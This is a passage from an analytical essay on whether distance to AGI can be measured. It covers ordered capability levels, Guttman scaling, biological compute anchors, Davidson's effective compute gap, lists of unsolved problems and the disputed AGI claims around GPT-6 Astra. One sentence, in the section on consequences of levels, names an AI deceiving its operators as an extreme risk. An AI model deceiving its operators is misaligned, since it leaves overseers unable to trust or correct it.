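This is a good defence of the list and the profile. The zero for memory storage was specific and checkable, and Hassabis still named continual learning as an unsolved problem in 2026. The defence is weaker for the total. GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 points under one reasonable marking scheme, and a later model with 70 would have improved under that scheme. Khoja and Hiscott claim more than this when they describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, because their own analysis shows that some of the missing points are much harder to get than others.

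## The view that progress is a series of ordered levels or milestones

An ordered list of AI milestones could describe progress without a unit or weights, as long as systems reach the milestones in the same order. Similarly, a climber at Camp 3 on Everest has passed Camps 1 and 2 and has Camp 4 ahead, however many metres separate the camps. A system could then be described as "two steps short" of AGI, although "halfway to AGI" would still have no meaning.

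Each step can also have a consequence that people can prepare for. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation in levels, so lawmakers can write one rule for cars whose driver must watch the road and another for cars whose driver may sleep. An ECI score of 162.5 gives a government nothing comparable to act on. When Google DeepMind published a set of levels for AGI in 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed it because he hoped people could point to it whenever a policy needed a definition, and then move on to what to do about AGI (Clark 2023, *Import AI 348*).

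### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

That ladder comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which classifies systems by performance and breadth. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent adults. Breadth is either narrow or general.

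| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
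| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. No level requires physical work. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics, and so rated them Emerging overall.

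Rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on this scale. Legg's original idea of a machine that can do what people typically can best matches the Competent level, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso. The scale doesn't rank every pair of systems, though. AlphaGo, for example, has a higher performance level than ChatGPT but handles a narrower range of tasks.

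In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the levels and reported that systems from around 2024 were only Emerging. They also objected that the levels give breadth just two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the five grades they proposed instead, which depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) adapts the idea to robots, with levels that run from a machine that can reliably do one thing, such as grasp an object, to an all-purpose helper. Any rating of a 2026 model would be a judgement, because Morris and colleagues described what a test for the levels should look like but didn't build one.

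### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented a different scale to its staff at a company meeting in July 2024, according to Sina's *OpenAI推五级评估系统！评估AI能力达到什么水平* (2026). The five levels are chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems about as well as an educated person; agents, which act on a user's behalf; innovators, which help to invent things; and organisations, which can do all the work of an organisation. OpenAI said it was then on the first level but close to the second.

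OpenAI's first reasoning model came out two months later, and agents followed. In August 2026, according to Infobae, chief executive Sam Altman expected the Astra models to be the company's first that could invent new things in a way that mattered. He considered this ability especially close to what he means by AGI. It matches the fourth level, so AGI in his sense would come one level below the top.

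The second of these levels adds problem-solving, the third adds independence, and the fourth adds originality, but systems need not acquire these properties in that order. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability, since a developer can change how much the user has to be involved while keeping the same model and tools. Morris and colleagues likewise grade autonomy separately from performance. An agent may therefore be less supervised than a reasoner without being more capable.

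### How to check an order

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to check whether a set of questions has a single order. On a Guttman scale, passing a higher step implies passing all lower ones. School arithmetic comes close, because a child who can do long division can nearly always subtract.

On a scale with four steps, ordered from lowest to highest, a system's results can be written as four digits, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The pattern 1110 fits the scale, but 1011 is an error because the system passed the third and fourth steps and failed the second. Of the 16 possible patterns, only 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 fit. With n steps, n + 1 of the 2ⁿ patterns fit. A ten-step ladder therefore allows only 11 of 1,024 patterns, so proposing a ladder that long is a bold claim about which results will occur.

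One way to count errors is to find the smallest number of results that would have to change for the pattern to fit. Changing the 0 in 1011 gives 1111, so the pattern has one error. A stricter method starts from the number of passes. A system with three passes should have the pattern 1110, and 1011 differs from this in two places, so it has two errors. For a group of systems,

reproducibility = 1 − errors / (number of systems × number of steps)

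If five systems have the patterns 1000, 1100, 1110, 1011 and 1111, the first method gives one error in 20 results, so reproducibility is 0.95. The stricter method gives 0.90, which still meets Guttman's rule of thumb.

If we can reorder the levels after testing, one system's results can never refute the claim that the levels are ordered. For example, a system that passes levels 1, 3 and 4 but fails level 2 fits the order once we move level 2 to the top. Two systems refute the claim if one passes level A but fails level B and the other passes B but fails A, because no order fits both.

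A few errors don't show that the idea is wrong. The ECI formula becomes a Guttman scale when the slopes are extremely steep, because a model then scores nearly 100% on every benchmark whose difficulty is below its capability and nearly 0% on every benchmark whose difficulty is above it. Real slopes are much gentler, so some errors would occur even if all the scores depended on a single ability.

### Moravec's paradox

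People who define levels of machine progress tend to borrow the order from human life, in which everyone learns to grasp a cup and only a few learn to play master-level chess. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines had gained abilities in roughly the opposite order. Computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but they could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently. Grasping a cup feels easy because we don't notice most of the work it takes.

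Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it couldn't hold a conversation. ChatGPT could in 2023, but it would have lost to any chess champion. These two abilities therefore can't be ordered as milestones in a way that fits both systems.

Defenders of ordered levels can answer that Deep Blue was a narrow system, and that levels of progress toward AGI only have to rank general ones. They can also leave out physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. Both restrictions are reasonable, but they preserve the order by excluding the counterexamples, and the second excludes abilities that some definitions of AGI include.

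Language models fit an ordered series of steps better, because a model ahead on one benchmark is usually ahead on others. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" pattern is an exception. Depending on where the pass marks are set, a Claude model that is good at operating a computer and an OpenAI model that is good at advanced mathematics could each fail a step that the other passes, as Deep Blue and ChatGPT do.

### Famous theorems before ordinary jobs

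In mathematics, language models have reached milestones in the order most people would expect. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023, performed nearly as well as the best school competitors in 2025, and were solving decades-old open problems by mid-2026.

The last of these steps went quickly. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published results on 372 more problems on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime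 numbers.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. The October results alone cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements.

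Many people had expected a machine this good at mathematics to be good at nearly everything. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel later conceded that Sanderson had been right, and asked whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, while people still did many jobs that it couldn't automate. By November 2026 this had happened. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems, and agents still failed many ordinary jobs, including most of the freelance projects in one prominent test.

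On OpenAI's ladder this looks like the pattern 11010, with a pass at level 4 (innovators) but failures at level 3 (agents) and level 5 (organisations). But the pattern depends on the pass marks, which the names of the levels don't specify. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 successes are about 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the successes as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems. In the same month, the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that take people two to four hours. The pattern is 11110 if one success is enough to pass a level and 11000 if a pass requires success at least half the time, and both patterns fit a Guttman scale.

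The error appears only if the pass mark is lower for inventing than for ordinary work. A lower mark is reasonable because no person had solved any of the open problems, whereas skilled staff complete most of their ordinary tasks. The reversal is real because AI was ahead of people on the higher step and behind them on the lower one.

### What happens when a system reaches a step

Levels are also attractive because each one is supposed to bring known consequences, but the results here have been mixed too. Morris and colleagues linked Expert AGI to mass job displacement, and Virtuoso AGI and above to the most extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators. They expected fully autonomous agents to become practical only at about the Virtuoso level, where a model outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most tasks. By 2026, long before any model reached that level, companies were selling agents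 that worked unsupervised for hours. Their paper allowed for this, since a system with uneven abilities may be ready to work alone in the areas where it is strong. But in that case the consequence depends on the system's abilities in particular areas rather than its overall level.

The theorems had fewer consequences than their fame suggested. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, although he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could put some of them to practical use. Understanding them may take a while, because Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł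 complained that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had expected an explanation because human proofs usually provide one.

Milestones are more informative when they are close to the outcome people care about. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what would considerably change their views on whether AI could take over AI research. They most often named coding. One wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A model that could do this would be doing part of an AI researcher's job, so judging whether it could do the rest would take less inference than judging from an olympiad medal.

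### Graphs of abilities

Even if abilities don't arrive in one order, some may depend on others. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) proposed mapping these dependencies to find early warning signs, which it calls canaries after the birds miners used to detect bad air. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) sets out the method in more detail. Experts first choose an event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and list milestones on the way to it. They then draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first allows progress on the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a canary, and so is a bottleneck that blocks the way to something important.

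Their worked example is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for use in new situations. It has an incoming arrow from compact representations, because raw sensory data takes up too much space to store. Arrows lead from flexible memory to five other abilities:

- reinterpreting old data in light of new information
- learning from changing data
- learning continually
- acting where rewards come late
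- reasoning by analogy

If each arrow means that the first ability is necessary for the second, a system can have none of the seven abilities, only compact representations, or both compact representations and flexible memory with any or none of the other five. That gives 1 + 1 + 2⁵ = 34 combinations. A seven-step ladder would allow only eight, while seven unrelated abilities would allow 128. The graph is therefore less restrictive than a ladder, but it still rules out 94 of the 128 combinations.

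Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a partial order. One system is ahead of another if it has all the same abilities and at least one more. If two systems both have flexible memory, but only the first learns continually and only the second reasons by analogy, neither is ahead. They aren't tied either, because their abilities differ. Nobody can say which is closer to AGI without deciding how much each ability counts, which brings back the weights that ordered levels were meant to avoid.

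The arrows can be wrong too. Cremer and Whittlestone offer theirs as first hypotheses for other experts to check. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and zero for storing long-term memories, which counts against the arrow from flexible memory to analogy. We could keep the arrow by counting the context window as memory, or by taking it to mean only that progress in memory helps with analogy, not that it's necessary. But arrows with that weaker meaning don't rule out any combination of abilities, so they can't put any two systems in order.

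A graph is still more useful than a list for deciding what to watch. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an earlier list of canaries that included fully autonomous driving and systems that could answer complex questions. Chatbots were answering such questions within three years, while driverless taxis still serve only some cities. The list had no arrows between its items, so it gave no reason to expect either one first or to think that one would help bring about the other.

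### Whether broad levels survive local reversals

Defenders of Google DeepMind's levels can accept all these reversals. A level requires a certain performance on most tasks, so a system can fail some easy tasks and excel at some hard ones without changing the order of the levels. The levels form a perfect Guttman scale by definition, because a system that reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks has also reached the 50th on those same tasks.

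This reply works, but a system's level then depends heavily on how "most" is defined. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably not 100%, and don't give an exact figure. On a test of 20 tasks, for example, system X might be superhuman at 17 and no better than an unskilled person at the other three, while system Y matches the median skilled adult at 18 and an unskilled person at two. If a level requires 90% of the tasks, or 18, Y is Competent and X is only Emerging. If it requires 85%, or 17, Y is still Competent, but X moves from Emerging, the lowest of the five levels, to Superhuman, the highest.

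A small change in the required share matters mainly for models with jagged profiles, and current models are very jagged. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) removes the ambiguity by requiring a minimum score in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. X would then stay at the lowest level until it improved on its three weak tasks, even if it proved many more theorems.

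Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide when to change them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the levels make it harder to move the goalposts, since a critic can't simply replace one meaning of "not AGI" with a stricter one. But it also finds that no procedure governs revisions, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems the levels would rate.

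## The view that distance lies in the remaining compute or research

Scores and levels describe what AI systems can do now. Another way to define the distance to AGI is by how much more compute or research developers need to reach it, which they could estimate without grading current systems.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, is the obvious thing to count. It has a true zero, and companies know how much they have used. But nobody has trained an AGI, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how much compute it would take.

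### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train it. Human brains are the only known example of the intelligence she had in mind, so she compared training such an AI with how brains learn and how they evolved.

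| Anchor | Comparison | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
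| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Each value is the middle of a wide range and assumes the algorithms of 2020. The highest value is ten trillion (10¹³) times the lowest. The weights add up to 90% because, as Epoch AI explains, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, took about 10²³ operations.

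Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could buy each year by multiplying the money available by the operations per dollar. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the rising supply meets the falling requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post introducing the work, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

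The dates vary much less than the requirements because the supply of compute grows exponentially. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the dates that Cotra's method produces for different requirements: 2043 for about 10³³ operations, 2050 for 10³⁶ and 2062 for 10³⁹. A millionfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only 19 years. This supports Karnofsky's defence of the method, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, as a way to set rough limits on the date. Yudkowsky objected that machines needn't use computation the way brains or evolution do, so the biological totals are a poor guide to what a machine needs. If he is right, even rough limits based on those totals are unreliable.

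### What moved the date

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance of it by 2030. One reason she gave was that AI had improved faster than she expected. Another was that training on short tasks might be enough, which gives more weight to a lower anchor. She also lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, so part of the change came from redefining the end point.

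Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and finds that she was close on spending and on the price of compute. Her largest error was assuming that better algorithms would make each operation about 30% more productive every year, when the data suggest that productivity roughly tripled every year. Over five years, an operation becomes 3.7 times as productive at her rate and 243 times as productive if it triples every year.

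Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for something they have never built. Her argument was reasonable, but algorithms have improved much faster at the frontier than on the older and easier task in the study.

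With the newer figures, the compute available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor would take about 11 years, which gives 2031. With Cotra's 30% for algorithms and the same growth in hardware and spending, it would take 17 years, which gives 2037. Her own date was later still because she expected spending on the largest training run to grow by only 3% a year once it reached about $200 billion. That slowdown may still happen, since companies can't multiply their spending every year forever.

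### Davidson's effective compute gap

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson built on her model in 2023. He uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one operation counts as ten.

Davidson asks how long the transition to AGI would take once AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. An AI can "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could adapt to it within a year. The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do 20%. Davidson calls this gap a "capabilities distance" and divides it by speed to estimate how long the transition would take.

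Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Data on people suggest a smaller gap of about two orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain is associated with roughly five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, although Davidson admits this is a heroic extrapolation.

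The assumed gap largely determines the answer. In Davidson's simplest model, companies cross one order of magnitude by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. The rest takes longer, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. For gaps of two or more,

years ≈ (gap in orders of magnitude − 1) / 0.4

A gap of two takes 2.5 years, a gap of four takes 7.5, and a gap of eight takes 17.5. This model leaves out AI's contribution to AI research. Davidson's full model includes that contribution, along with more obstacles to investment, and gives about 5 years for a gap of four. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, the median was 3 years and the middle 80% of results ran from under 1 year to about 12.

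A larger gap doesn't mean that AGI is further away. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations. If it is six, AI can do them at 10³⁰. With the larger gap, useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research, so Davidson's model predicts that AGI arrives sooner. The gap covers only the stretch from 20% of tasks to AGI, so it doesn't measure how far present systems are from either point.

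To measure this distance, we would need to know what share of cognitive tasks AI can already do, which Davidson says is hard to measure. We would also need to know how much compute AGI requires in total, which affects his results more than any other input. His median date for AI that can automate all cognitive tasks is 2043 with Cotra's distribution of requirements and 2034 with one centred on 10³¹ operations.

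### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed a figure that allows a partial test. In a post on loss, Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and many of the models used considerably less.

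Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the frontier. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, and much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He also warned that a law covering only models above 10²⁶ operations could miss capable ones. Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10²⁵.

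Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a rough comparison. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told him the model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that future ones would be much bigger. Models have improved enormously since then, and most of Anthropic's still used less than that, though a reply to backslashN's post suggests that Claude Fable, the strongest, may have used more.

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times below even the lowest of Cotra's anchors. However, the anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to convert the figure into effective compute. The result depends on how fast algorithms improved over the six years in between:

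| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10²⁶ operations in 2026, in 2020 equivalents | Orders of magnitude left to the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 7 × 10²⁸ | 5.6 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' estimate) | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 |

The first and last rows differ by four orders of magnitude, as much as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap. Counting operations more carefully wouldn't settle the difference. Researchers estimate the quality of algorithms by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance, and they measure performance with benchmarks. Calculating effective compute therefore depends on grading present systems, which it was supposed to make unnecessary, and has all the problems that benchmarks have.

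The evidence therefore counts against physical compute as a measure of distance, but some of it supports Davidson's model. He predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and this seems to be happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is confident that growth in training compute isn't the reason and thinks that much of the speedup comes from AI itself.

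In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the view of Cotra, who now works at METR, that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Her judgement is about speed and doesn't replace her 2020 estimate of how much compute is needed.

Some forecasters estimate the effective compute still needed without using biological comparisons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This bases the estimate on what models have done, but it also makes the end point depend on how task length relates to ability beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

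### Lists of missing abilities

More compute brings AGI closer only if existing methods could reach it. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build AGI in 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. If AGI requires an ability that no amount of training with those methods could produce, the compute requirement is infinite and the remaining compute isn't a meaningful distance. The remaining work is then research, which is usually described as a list of unsolved problems.

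Besides continual learning and memory, Hassabis's list includes reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide. Models can solve hard math problems but still make basic logical errors.

Sceptics who doubt that larger models will be enough also name continual learning and reliability, and add problems such as these:

- planning at several levels, as when making a sandwich involves getting bread, which involves walking to the kitchen
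- learning from video, which doesn't divide into neat units as text does
- learning from few examples, as people do
- coping with situations unlike those in the training data

Such a gap can be wide, as it is in learning from few examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play if a game lasts ten minutes. It then practised against itself for the equivalent of thousands of years.

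People who build these systems have also worried about reliability. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be unreliability. He compared them with self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything long before they were reliable enough to trust.

Language models have made progress on at least one of these problems, reliability, although some sceptics say they have made none on any of them. The length of software task that models complete 80% of the time has risen a great deal, though 80% is still far from the 99.99% that some jobs demand. A list that marks each problem as solved or unsolved can't show such partial progress. Partial progress may also be why Hassabis could bring his date for AGI forward while continual learning stayed on his list.

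### Fast progress on a long road

In *AI is Racing Forward*, published by Second Thoughts in late 2024, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that AI could be improving very quickly and still have a long way to go, like a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He rejected both the common argument that rapid progress is evidence that AGI is near and the sceptics' frequent response that progress has stalled.

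Newman expected AGI to be far off because we mostly test AI on things it is ready to attempt. We can easily test whether an AI can pass the bar exam, but not whether it can practise law. Nobody was asking a chatbot to run a classroom of eight-year-olds or turn around a struggling team, so nobody had found out what would go wrong. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate, and can't react to either.

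One reader replied that several of Newman's examples reflect a lack of access more than a lack of intelligence, since an AI that could read a team's emails and messages might diagnose the team's problems quite well. The reply is fair, and companies have since given agents much more of this access. But it doesn't address the point about the robot, that some weaknesses become visible only after a system overcomes earlier ones.

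Newman's best historical example is o1, the first reasoning model, which could sustain a long chain of reasoning because of a new training method, not greater scale. He expected AGI to need several more advances of this kind and doubted that AI could take the lead in making them. METR's findings at Anthropic weaken the case for that doubt, because AI is now speeding up the research, though people still direct it.

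Both the speed of progress and the remaining distance can change. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Newman says that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. The industry could grow this fast partly because chip factories, digital text and office computers already existed, and he expects some of these advantages to run out. A forecast that assumes a short distance and a constant speed could therefore be wrong about both.

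### Why a count is not a distance

Some problems are harder than others, so researchers could solve most of the problems on a list and still have most of the wait ahead. Suppose four problems would take one, one, two and six years, and separate teams work on all of them at once. After two years the teams have solved three of the four, or 75% of the list, but two-thirds of the six-year wait remains. If researchers had to solve the problems one after another, the total would be ten years.

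The number of problems also depends on how people divide them. Hassabis lists memory and continual learning separately, but a system that could store what it learned each day and use it later might solve both. Reliability could turn out to be many problems, one for each kind of mistake.

The list may also be incomplete, as Newman's robot illustrates. If solving each problem has a 50% chance of exposing another, a list of four grows to a total of eight on average. If the chance is 80%, it grows to 20. Nobody knows the real chance or can infer it from the original list.

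Lists are more useful for deciding what to test, because people can check each item without agreeing on a definition of AGI. For example, a company could give a model an unfamiliar job for a month and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first. A new employee would normally improve in that time, and a model that can learn continually should too.

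## The view that there is no such quantity

Index scores, loss, task lengths, levels and lists of missing abilities all fall short as measures of the distance to AGI. Some critics think better measures won't help, and they give four reasons. AGI may have no single end point, intelligence may not come in amounts, success at one task may not lead towards general ability, and nothing sudden may happen when machines reach the human level. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

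### A cloud that looked like a point

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, each AI program did one thing, such as filtering spam or recognizing zip codes. "AGI" pointed towards far more general machines, which were so far off that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, because they have met some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

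If ability does lie on a single scale, three definitions might put AGI at 90, 100 and 130 points. A system at 10 then has 80, 90 or 120 points to go, so the longest distance is one and a half times the shortest. A system at 85 has 5, 15 or 45 points to go, so the longest is nine times the shortest. A system at 110 has passed two of the thresholds and is 20 points short of the third. As systems improve, the same three definitions stop giving even a rough answer to how far away AGI is.

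Toner argues that because AI systems' abilities are uneven, they will probably meet some definitions of AGI long before others. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general yet below human level in most ways. People can now use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, an AI that could run civilization without people, or a conscious machine that works like a brain.

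### The claims of September 2026

If Toner is right, a strong new model should lead well-informed people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and learning more about the model shouldn't settle the disagreement. OpenAI released such a model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026.

At the launch briefing, Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI didn't formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

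Three days after the launch, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces his post and Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that AGI had been achieved, but he defined it as an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, R&D World reports. Both men also had a commercial interest in promoting Astra, since OpenAI had trained it on about 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. Their statements are weak evidence about Astra, but they show how loosely the term AGI can be used.

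Brockman's indifference between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has some support. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that both models scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Any AGI threshold on that index would include both models or neither. OpenAI's own tests showed an improvement, but none of them has an agreed pass mark for AGI either.

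The AGI Society, a research association, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold. It checked Astra against the many tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, none of which is generally accepted. Astra's results ranged from 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on a test of automating office work. It scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, but the benchmark's makers say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Astra hadn't yet taken some of the other tests.

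The comparison also raised the question of what counts as the system. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra formalized and verified it. Counting both the solution and its verification towards AGI would treat the abilities of two systems as if they belonged to one.

Researchers who weren't promoting Astra also put the end point in different places. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first language models. Goertzel found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early user of the term, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less reading than a person does. As Toner's account predicts, better test results wouldn't settle a disagreement about how much a machine may read.

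### The OpenAI and Microsoft contract

Most people who disagree about AGI can leave the matter open, but for years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

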